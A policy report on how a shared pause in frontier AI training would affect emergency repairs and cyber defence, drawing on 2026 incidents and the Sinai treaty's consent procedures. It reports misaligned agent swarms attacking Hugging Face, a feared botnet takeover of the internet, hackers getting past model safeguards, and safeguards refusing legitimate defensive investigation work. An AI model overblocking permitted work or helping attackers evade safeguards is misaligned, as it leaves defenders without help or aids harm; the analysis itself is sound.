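A pause would do the most direct harm if it kept a developer from retraining a model to resist a new method of attack. The treaty would allow many such repairs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 6% of the amount that requires approval. Training a small classifier would take even fewer.

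Longer rounds of reinforcement learning could exceed the limit. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster as powerful as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips performs 10²³ operations in less than three hours, so waiting for two signatures could easily take longer than the training. The developer would also have to show the inspectors its training data, which might describe a flaw it has not yet fixed. An American company that suspected Chinese hackers would have to give this information to a Chinese inspector and wait for permission to continue.

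A company may also have a better defensive model but not release it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Defenders would then fall further behind what the laboratories have, while a thief who stole an unreleased model could attack with it. Amodei expects carefully built AI systems to be among the best tools against carelessly built or misused ones. The treaty mainly limits training, so a company could probably still release a model it had finished beforehand, but the treaty would prevent anyone from training a more powerful general model for defence.

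Both designs allow most of the testing that investigators need to diagnose a fault. Alaga and Schuett's design includes investigation as a separate step, and the treaty lets people run existing models. But the treaty's inspectors could limit the connections between chips so that a cluster can run models but not train them. Investigators who wanted to retrain copies of a model to find the cause of a fault would first have to get these limits lifted. Owners must also switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify, so a dispute over monitoring could shut down the computers investigators need.

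A regulator may also have a good reason to forbid a test. In some evaluations, the tester tries to bring out dangerous behaviour, so Alaga and Schuett compare them to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Reproducing a fault after an incident involves the same risk. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 stopped most evaluations of its most capable models, which is stricter than either design.

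A party may have permission to act, or a good case for it, and still hesitate for fear of seeming to cheat. From the outside, an emergency repair looks much like secret training, since in both cases a cluster suddenly starts work and its owner won't explain why. Under the draft treaty, the other parties would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, and they could respond with cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A cautious government might therefore ask first and lose those days. Direct contact would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

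Meanwhile, those outside the pause keep advancing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They also cite evidence that the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was. If that continued for two years, an outsider would need only about a ninth as many operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁴. Defenders in the countries that had paused would then have to use older models against attackers with newer ones. The treaty aims to prevent this by denying outsiders chips and, if necessary, stopping them by force, so its protection depends on how well it is enforced.

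Some dangers could also build up until the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett warn that improvements made on small models during a pause could combine into a sudden leap once developers regain full computing power. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, argued in 2023 that better chips would have a similar effect. Belrose assumed that chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, developers would get 32% more computing power for their money after a one-year pause, and 16 times as much after ten years. A leap caused by better chips could produce emergencies for which nobody had prepared, but chips would improve little during a pause of a few weeks or months.

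### How long it takes to get consent

The following example is this report's own and uses assumed figures. Six parties have agreed to a pause, the same as the number of companies that signed the White House Accord. One of them asks to depart from the pause in an emergency. Each party takes one day on average to answer, independently of the others, and all eventually agree. Response times follow an exponential distribution, so a party that has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in the next hour however long it has already taken.

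With six answers outstanding, the first arrives after a sixth of a day on average. Five are then outstanding, so the next takes another fifth of a day, and so on. The average wait for all six is

1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.45 days

If four approvals are enough, only the first four terms count.

| Rule | Average wait | Chance of approval within a day | Average wait if one party never answers |
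|---|---|---|---|
| All six must agree | 2.45 days | 6% | No limit |
| Any four must agree | 0.95 days | 61% | 1.28 days |
| Any one must agree | 4 hours | Over 99% | 4.8 hours |
| Notice only | None | No approval needed | None |

Requiring unanimity is slow because everyone has to wait for the slowest party. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, since a rival that gains from the delay can cause it without refusing, just by not answering. A rule that requires agreement from four of six parties still works if two don't answer, with an average wait of 2.08 days, but fails if three don't.

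The parties' response times may also be correlated, because the same weekend or crisis affects everyone. If all six always answered at the same moment, each of the three consent rules would take one day on average. Unanimity would become much faster, while waiting for any one party would take six times as long. A more worrying correlation is that every party may be slower in a crisis, when speed matters. If each party takes half a day on average in calm times but a day and a half in a crisis, unanimity takes 1.2 days in calm times and 3.7 days in a crisis.

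If parties can refuse, the gap widens between a rule that requires all six to agree and one that requires four. If each party independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all six agree 53% of the time, and at least four agree 98% of the time.

All these waits shrink in proportion if the parties answer faster. If each party takes an hour on average, unanimous approval takes about two and a half hours. The MIRI researchers' treaty requires two approvals for a medium-sized training run, which would take a day and a half on average if each inspector took a day on average. Neither design requires consent to shut a model down, so waiting for approval would delay repairs and new defensive tools but not the first steps of containment.

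### How a pause could help the response

A pause also reduces the number of emergencies. Each new frontier model can have faults nobody has seen before, and response teams must learn its behaviour from scratch. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If a pause delays such a swarm until developers can control it, that is worth far more than starting a response two days sooner.

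This benefit depends on pausing early enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, limits on training are no longer enough and governments would have to control its use as well. A pause also does not remove the dangers of models that people already have.

It could, however, give defenders time to catch up with those models. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems before defenders have used AI to secure them all. They argue from this that better defences cannot replace a halt, but it also supports combining the two. During a halt, defenders could keep repairing systems with existing models while attackers gained no stronger ones, but only if outsiders halted too.

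A slower pace also frees staff and computing power. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei thinks companies could then devote more resources to running their operations well, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Alaga and Schuett advise developers to plan in advance how they would use computing power that a pause leaves idle. A company could use idle chips and engineers in an emergency, as long as the pause allows it. Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical staff in November, which shows that companies can move people in this way, but not how much faster they would respond to an incident.

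Most of the work in an emergency, such as blocking accounts or patching ordinary software, doesn't require training a model and relies on models already in service or on no AI. The treaty would not restrict access to those models, but Alaga and Schuett's rule on similar models could.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the benefits of their scheme rest on plausible reasoning rather than evidence. The same is true of most of the harms, because no shared pause has yet taken place. Both depend on how long the pause lasts. A six-week pause is unlikely to prevent many new dangers, but it also gives outsiders little time to catch up. Its effect on emergencies therefore depends mainly on whether developers can still repair their models and keep them in service. A pause of several years could prevent far more harm if everyone took part, but any developers who kept working could leave defenders dangerously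 outmatched.

### Does safety research stall without stronger models?

A pause helps more if researchers can use the time to make AI safer. Belrose's main argument in 2023 was that they could not. Researchers learn to align a model by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Safety researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thought most of the theories they produced later proved wrong or irrelevant.

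Belrose also thought that safety and capability research were almost inseparable, so stopping one would stall the other. Governments would want to check whether safety projects might also make models more capable, and these checks would slow the projects, as drug regulation slows medical research.

Amodei also thinks researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023, but in September 2026 he called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

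The events of 2026 support him on this point. OpenAI could study the July attack by running new tests on existing models, and it still had to look for the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in the autumn. Belrose's historical comparison is also weaker than it seems, because researchers had no capable general models before 2020 but would keep their existing ones during a pause.

Belrose's argument is stronger against a halt of many years. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They conclude that developers must stop before that point. But researchers could then not test their solutions on those models, and would have to judge from weaker ones whether it was safe to continue. Amodei's claim doesn't settle this, because he has in mind an extra year or two during which companies keep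 training models. Nobody knows how long researchers could keep learning something new from current models.

Safety and capability research overlap, which is a problem even for a short pause. Alaga and Schuett concede that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, makes models both safer and more capable. They would let such work continue with limited data and computing power and a cap on capability gains. If a pause banned all training instead, Belrose's prediction would largely come true however good the existing models were, because researchers could observe a fault but couldn't test a correction. Allowing developers to fine-tune and test existing models would avoid most of this problem and also let them repair a model in an emergency.

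## What did defenders need during the cyberattacks of 2026?

The cyberattacks of 2026 give some idea of what defenders would have lost under a shared pause. Security teams used frontier models that year to find flaws in software, investigate break-ins and test fixes. Developers sold some of these models to the public and reserved others for selected organisations.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

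On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a finished model that it was withholding from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic (2026) said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before other models caught up. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, but committed $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

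Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations that met its entry conditions.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts that the project finds many flaws, some of them dangerous, but points out that almost none had a patch. He finds "something fishy" in the data and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000, which counts discoveries rather than repairs. Anthropic similarly writes that progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch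 what AI finds.

It is less clear whether Mythos had a real lead in April. By July a model on sale to the public could do comparable work. Searchlight Cyber, a security firm, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress, the website software, that could have given attackers control of hundreds of millions of sites. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25. Attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the patch came out. If Mythos was ahead in April, its partners had roughly three months before others could buy something similar.

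### OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders

OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. On 22 June, it introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, along with tools for writing patches (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). It later divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted to allow work such as incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for cybersecurity.

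A related project, Patch the Planet, helps the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may use. According to OpenAI, security engineers check the models' findings before passing them on, then help write and test patches. In the first week, work across 19 software projects found hundreds of bugs and led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed reports, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) by the security firm Trail of Bits. Many more findings were still in confidential disclosure.

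The attack on Hugging Face in July showed why adjusted safeguards matter to defenders. Hugging Face used a language model to help detect the intrusion, then had to review about 17,000 events to reconstruct it. Its staff first tried the frontier models they had access to, but the models' safeguards repeatedly interfered with the work, according to *OpenAI's Models Go Rogue*, a podcast by the security company WatchGuard. The safeguards presumably reacted to evidence of an attack much as they would to a request for help with one. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to the security vendor Pixee (2026). OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders only afterwards. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, now tests 46 models on defensive tasks and records how often each refuses.

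### The attack on print-management servers

On 27 August PaperCut, whose software manages printing for schools, offices and other organisations, publicly warned of security flaws in its servers. A patched version was available before the attack began four days later. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used hundreds of AI agents to break into servers that still had the flaws.

GreyNoise was already watching the attacker's infrastructure and recorded the times. The attacker set up an empty workspace at 14:45 UTC on 31 August and broke into the first real target, in Australia, at 18:40, just under four hours later. The attacker had full control of that organisation's network a little over two hours after that. When the main campaign started the next morning, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within the first hour. They eventually compromised at least 440 servers,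 204 of them in education, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

The damage varied more than these totals suggest. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker did not immediately follow up every break-in. The attacker also had imperfect control over the agents. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid but broke into servers in several of them, including Brazil and South Africa.

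The agents ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker directed them with OpenAI's Codex software but did not use OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so the company could not have withdrawn a copy if the attacker had downloaded one.

Organisations that had installed the patch were safe from these flaws, and a Cloudflare firewall stopped the attacker in at least one case. GreyNoise worked around the clock with incident response companies to warn victims. None of these defences required a new frontier model. The victims needed to install an existing patch within four days, and at least 395 organisations had not done so.

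### Which models found the PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 a developer working on it noticed signs of a fault in how it manages memory, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. Nobody then knew how an attacker could use the fault, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, so the work stalled. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language's development, later called the delay a structural failure and blamed its security team's decision process and a lack of resources, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

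The Foundation asked Calif, a Californian security firm and partner in Patch the Planet, to audit PHP. The audit and the later discoveries led to a repair.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately trace a way to take over servers to the fault noticed in 2024 |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company that Google owns, reports another way |
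| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Information leaks, and the PHP project moves the release of the fix from 22 to 21 October |
| 21 October | The project publishes the fix |

Calif found its flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). OpenAI had given a small number of companies access to the model on 26 June (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards*, 2026) and released it in July (Mother Jones, *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet*, 2026). The model used for the first discovery was therefore already deployed.

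The answer for Wiz is less certain. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own system, Wiz Atlas, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*. In October, Mother Jones described Argon as Google's latest release, so Wiz may have had access to it before the public did. But Wiz also used AI to test patches in the following weeks, and may have started using Argon only then.

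People worked alongside the models. A Wiz researcher had asked an agent to check whether a WordPress flaw also affected another website system. After eight hours, the agent reported that the other system was unaffected but that it had found a problem in PHP itself. It could not explain the problem correctly, and the researchers took days to understand and reproduce it, according to Financiarul's *O eroare PHP descoperită cu AI a dus la oprirea preventivă*. Claude Mythos and Daybreak Red later helped to check reports, while people decided what was serious and how to fix it, according to @IT.

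### Repairing PHP before the attackers caught up

The repair took 71 days from first report to release. OpenAI attributed this to major changes in PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. About 15 people, some from competing companies, shared information almost daily for several weeks without a contract.

Secrecy broke down before the agreed release time. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate at about 15:00 UTC, and by 19:30 the PHP project had announced that it would release the fix earlier than planned. Half an hour later Calif accidentally published a video of a successful demonstration. The next morning Chainguard, which had received the fix in confidence, published repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while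 other users still could not install it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that some websites were already protected because Cloudflare had updated its firewall about nine hours before the disclosure, including for customers on its free plan.

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and services in Finland and Japan were also disrupted.

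Attackers clearly knew something about the flaws before the fix was public, but they may not have broken into anything. The earliest known attempt, on 17 October, hit a decoy run by the team of Amazon's CJ Moses. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, and Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* notes that nothing shows AI was responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's director, said that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Her statement is consistent with the attempt Amazon saw if she meant successful break-ins.

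ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* explains that the security company Sophos announced one successful breach and then withdrew the report. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins and quoted experts who considered the threat overblown. The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit in practice, but defenders had also prepared for two months, so the small number of break-ins is weak evidence of what would have happened without a patch. Tomer Schwartz, Wiz's chief technology officer, thinks a leak one month earlier would have led to a very different situation.

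### More flaws than people to fix them

The PHP flaws were part of a broader rise in reported vulnerabilities. A few years ago, the largest technology providers and open-source projects might have reported a couple of dozen critical vulnerabilities in a month. They now report about 600 in a typical month, according to Epoch AI's figures in Mother Jones. OpenAI expects its own vulnerability findings to "increase sharply in the coming months".

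Attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6% of vulnerabilities, and that share does not seem to be rising, according to Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). At that rate, attackers would exploit 30 to 36 of the 600, though critical flaws in widely used software are probably more attractive than average. Daniel says attackers once needed months to turn a published flaw into a usable tool and now need hours or days. Companies therefore have less time to test whether a patch will break their systems.

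The PHP Foundation faced this with one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Since July the project had published 15 vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received regular updates, so many websites could not simply install the new release.

OpenAI drew up a five-stage plan from the experience:

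1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, using frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, receive early notice.
3. Governments join the response.
4. The circle widens to more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

Brockman thinks even this process is too slow and manual for the number of flaws he expects. He suggests that governments may have to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps repair other people's servers.

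### What a stop would have changed

The following answers are inferences. They assume that all American developers had stopped one activity shortly before each event, while DeepSeek and other foreign developers continued. Stopping access means that nobody outside the American developers could use their closed models.

| Event | Stop to training | Stop to general release | Stop to access |
|---|---|---|---|
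| Project Glasswing (from April) | No effect, because Mythos Preview already existed | No effect, because Anthropic was withholding it anyway | Ends the partners' work with the model |
| Hugging Face's investigation (July) | No effect | No effect | Little effect on the analysis that moved to an open-weight model |
| Attack on print servers (August) | No effect | No effect | No effect on the attacker's model; defenders lose AI help with detection and analysis |
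| PHP flaws (August to October) | No effect on GPT-5.6 Sol | Little effect, because Sol was already on sale | Takes away the main model used to find the flaws and test the fix |

Stopping access to models would have harmed defenders by far the most, and the US government's shutdown of two Anthropic models shows that this could happen. Stopping general release would have mattered more if it had begun before July. Calif might still have received GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's partner, but Searchlight Cyber and other independent researchers would have needed OpenAI's approval to use it.

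The PHP repair is also a small real-world test of whether pauses delay repairs, because it overlapped with OpenAI's pauses in August and September. OpenAI's own researchers may have lost some tools, since they had reported another way to exploit PHP only two days before the September pause. But Calif and Wiz could keep using released models, and OpenAI attributed the two months to the difficulty of the repair, not to its pauses. This is only one case, but it suggests that short pauses in training need not delay a repair when defenders can still use released models.

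If every developer, including DeepSeek, had stopped training well before 2026, the print-server attacker would have had a weaker model, and the PHP fault might have remained too difficult to exploit, as it had been since 2024. Defenders would also have had weaker tools, but they would have faced fewer emergencies. The fault would still have been there to exploit once a developer broke the pause.

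Consent rules matter most in the last hours of such a response. The PHP project set a new release date four and a half hours after the leak began. If the project had needed unanimous consent to use a model for a final test of the fix, and getting it had taken almost two and a half days, as in the earlier six-party example, it would have had to either wait or release the fix without that test.

### Does limited access hurt defenders more than attackers?

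Supporters of limited access want defenders to have the strongest models first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on launch day that withholding Mythos "sounds necessary to me", because the software industry needed time to prepare. OpenAI calls this head start the "Defender's Window". Its length depends on how soon other models catch up. Mother Jones estimates that open-weight models lag by 6 to 12 months, while Epoch AI estimates four. The PHP repair took 71 days, less than either estimate. Installing the fix on old systems takes longer, so a head start does not protect everyone.

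Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at Aisle, opposes restricting cyber-capable AI models but fairly describes the case for it in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. A capable model lets people without years of training carry out sophisticated attacks. Access controls will not stop a determined government, but they can make attacks harder and reduce the number of people able to exploit a new flaw quickly.

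Baloo objects that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, since they cannot judge how serious a flaw is without knowing what it allows. Large companies can make up for a missing model with staff and money, but small firms and public bodies cannot. Baloo compares the restrictions with the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. Hugging Face's experience in July supports her view. So does the comparison in Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, which notes that users could apply GPT-5.6 Sol to security work fairly broadly but could not do the same with Claude Fable 5.

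In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has strong models, because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and can examine their software before releasing it. He says attackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind the best, and are unlikely to rely on closed models, whose developers monitor users and block attackers. He wants developers to make closed models widely available while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly, and he wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models.

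The print-server attack fits Saxe's description of attackers well, but other cases do not. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an unsophisticated criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in January and February. In October, according to Mother Jones, hackers largely automated attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions with help from models made by Anthropic, Musk's company and the Chinese developer Moonshot, getting past some of the safeguards. Attackers do use closed models, so access controls can deprive them of some help. Saxe was also writing on 1 July, before the print-server attack, when he could still say that attacks had not changed greatly.

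Both critics have a commercial interest in open access. Aisle uses AI to find and repair software flaws, and Saxe left Meta in February to co-found Abundance Security. Anthropic and OpenAI, in contrast, have an interest in vetted programmes, which bring them large customers and good publicity. Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move".

Limited access is easiest to justify when it lasts a few months, covers only the newest abilities and admits small organisations quickly. Hugging Face needed approval before its investigation, not after it. But even unrestricted access would have done little to help most victims of the print-server attack, who did not install an already available patch in time.

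## What happened when emergencies struck under limits on troop movements?

Some treaties limit the troops and weapons a country may keep in part of its own territory. A government that needs to exceed those limits in an emergency is in a similar position to an AI developer that needs its rivals' permission to depart from a shared pause, though no developer has yet had to ask. After 2011 Egypt fought an insurgency in Sinai, where its peace treaty with Israel kept most of its army out. It usually got Israel's consent to exceed the limits, often within days. In the 1990s Russia fought a war in Chechnya, inside an area where a European treaty capped its tanks and armoured vehicles. Russia broke the limits, and the other parties later loosened them.

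### The four zones of the Sinai treaty

Israel captured Sinai in 1967 and returned it under the 1979 treaty. In return, Egypt agreed to keep most of the peninsula almost free of soldiers, so that an army heading for Israel would have to cross a wide desert in plain view. The treaty's military annex divides the area into four strips.

| Zone | Location | Forces allowed | Ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
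| A | Western Sinai, next to the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised infantry division | 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks, 480 armoured personnel vehicles, 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions with light weapons and wheeled vehicles | 4,000 personnel |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and international observers | No Egyptian soldiers |
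| D | A narrow strip on the Israeli side | Four Israeli infantry battalions | 4,000 personnel, 180 armoured personnel vehicles, no tanks or artillery |

Egypt may fly combat aircraft only over Zone A and Israel only over Zone D. The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), a body independent of the United Nations, has supervised these limits since April 1982. The annex requires observers to inspect at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either side.

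The annex has no clause for emergencies, but the treaty allows the two countries to change the security arrangements "by mutual agreement". They did so in 2005, before Israel left Gaza, to replace an Egyptian police battalion at Rafah, on the Gaza border, with better-armed border guards. The MFO's *Our Mission* lists amendments to the 2005 deal in 2007, 2018 and 2021.

### How Egypt got consent

In January 2011, as mass protests threatened President Hosni Mubarak's government, Egypt asked Israel for permission to send soldiers into Sinai (Arab News, 2011). Israel agreed to two battalions, about 800 soldiers, and they moved in on 30 January, five days after the protests began, according to CBS News' *Israel Agrees To Some Egyptian Troops In Sinai*. The soldiers stayed near Sharm el-Sheikh, at the southern tip of the peninsula and far from most of Israel, which probably made it easier for Israel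 to agree.

Israel was more hesitant about forces near its border. In August 2011, Egypt's Operation Eagle brought about 2,500 troops and 250 armoured vehicles into Sinai (Council on Foreign Relations, *Eagle Has Landed in Sinai*). Militants then attacked Israelis near the southern city of Eilat on 18 August. A week later, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, told The Economist that Israel would accept thousands more Egyptian troops with helicopters and armoured vehicles, but no more tanks. "Sometimes you have to subordinate strategic considerations to tactical needs," he said (Daily Alert, 2011). Within two days, he said that Israel did not intend to approve more troops in eastern Sinai for the time being (Pfeffer, 2011, *Barak*).

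A much more urgent case came a year later, on 5 August 2012, when gunmen killed 16 Egyptian soldiers and drove a stolen armoured vehicle into Israel. Egypt deployed attack helicopters the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel credits preparedness for averting deaths in Sinai attacks* (2012). Israel had never allowed this before. Its security cabinet approved the helicopters on 9 August, four days after the attack, polling ministers by telephone to save time. It limited the permission to several days and "a specific, pinpointed action". The Reuters report in LBCI's *Israel allows Egypt attack helicopters in Sinai* (2012) calls the approval retroactive in effect. However, Friedman (2012) reports that Barak had already given temporary permission, so Egypt may have had informal consent before the helicopters first opened fire on 8 August.

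Later that month Egypt also moved tanks into northern Sinai, this time without coordinating with Israel. Israel welcomed the campaign against the militants but protested about the tanks, directly and through American mediators, as The Washington Times (2012) reported on 21 August. Israel also asked Egypt to withdraw them, according to Daily Alert (2012). By about the end of August, all the tanks had left Zones B and C or were leaving, and the mortars were gone, according to an American email chain published by The Black Vault (2016). But the armoured vehicles and anti-tank missile launchers that Egypt had "unilaterally deployed" were still there, and observers had requested a special helicopter flight to count everything before the two countries met on 2 September. Israel therefore got Egypt to reverse the most threatening part of the move in roughly ten days, but had to negotiate over the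 rest.

*Israel: Egypt breaking peace treaty*, an AP report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, describes Egypt's duty to coordinate with Israel as giving Israel "a veto of sorts" over Egypt's security strategy. Israel used the veto sparingly because the same militants attacked both countries and Israel wanted Egypt to defeat them.

### From exception to standing procedure

The two governments handled most later requests through the Agreed Activities Mechanism. Under this mechanism, they agree on a deployment that exceeds the annex's limits, and the MFO checks it against the agreed terms instead of recording it as a violation. According to *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, a 2016 analysis from the Israeli security institute INSS, such exceptions require prior coordination, are temporary and reversible, and leave the treaty unchanged.

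In July 2013, after the Egyptian army had removed President Mohammed Morsi and attacks in Sinai had increased, Egypt asked Israel to allow two more infantry battalions there. Moshe Ya'alon, who had succeeded Barak as Israel's defense minister, reviewed and approved the request himself. The Times of Israel's *Israel allows two more Egyptian battalions into Sinai* (2013) reports that Egypt then had 11 infantry battalions, a tank battalion and attack helicopters in Sinai, all with Israel's formal approval. In July 2015, Israel approved further reinforcements in the same week as a wave of attacks by a group affiliated with Islamic State, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Approves Egypt’s Request to Bolster Sinai Military Forces* (2015).

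Permanent channels made such decisions easier. MFO officers meet liaison officers from both armies every day, and by 2014 the two countries' top commanders were also in almost daily contact, according to Yaari's *The New Triangle of Egypt, Israel, and Hamas* (2014). Brookings (2016) describes security and intelligence cooperation as strong even as Sinai became less stable. Yaari credits the enlarged Egyptian force with gaining the upper hand over the militants, partly through scorched-earth tactics against Bedouin villages. The published accounts identify no operation that failed because Israel refused or delayed consent, but governments would have had reasons to keep such a failure quiet.

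### When temporary deployments stayed

Egypt and Israel renewed the exceptions every month. This should have given Israel regular chances to end them, but Yaari found that it had the opposite effect. By January 2014 the Egyptian force in Zones B and C often approached the size of a light mechanised division, roughly the 22,000 troops that the annex allows in Zone A. The annex allows only 4,000 border guards in Zone B and no soldiers in Zone C. Yaari expected the arrangement to become an unannounced revision of the treaty. He saw an advantage in this, because a formal revision would have let politicians in either country attack the whole treaty.

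In JNS's *Israel challenges Egypt on secret Sinai military buildup*, the Israeli military expert Yagil Henkin says that Egypt would bring in forces, ask for approval afterwards and always receive it, then leave them there once the need had passed. Sources in JNS's *Cairo ups Sinai military presence in violation of peace treaty* say that Israel's approvals are always retroactive. The requests of January 2011 and July 2013 show that this is an exaggeration, but the events of August 2012 fit Henkin's account well.

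Egypt and Israel made one addition formal in November 2021. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt, Israel Agree on More Egypt Border Forces in Sinai* reported that they had agreed to increase the number and capabilities of Egypt's border guards at Rafah. The agreement gave the increase a clear legal basis, but also meant that it no longer depended on the insurgency.

The disputes sharpened during the war in Gaza, when Egypt and Israel no longer agreed on the main danger. Egypt feared that Israel would push Palestinians into Sinai, and reinforced the border to prevent it. DW's *Making sense of Egypt's alleged military buildup near Israel* (2025) reports that Egypt still said its troops were there to fight extremists, while Israel accused it of a threatening build-up. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. to press Egypt on military build up in Sinai* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the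 United States in September 2025 to press Egypt to reduce the build-up. Israeli officials claimed that Egypt had extended runways for fighter jets and built underground sites suitable for missiles. They had no evidence that Egypt stored missiles there, and an Egyptian official denied the claims. The Israelis also complained that the MFO was flying far fewer inspection flights.

By late 2026 an Israeli website estimated that Egypt had about 40,000 soldiers in Sinai, and it cited another estimate of 180 battalions. The annex's ceilings for Zones A and B add up to 26,000. But the two estimates are hard to reconcile, because together they imply about 220 soldiers per battalion, roughly half the size of the battalions Egypt sent in January 2011. In Asharq Al-Awsat, the retired Egyptian general Samir Farag denies any violation, and another general, Osama al-Gamal, says the Israeli reports mix real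 events with unproven estimates. Al-Gamal accepts that Egypt strengthened its presence to fight terrorism and secure its borders.

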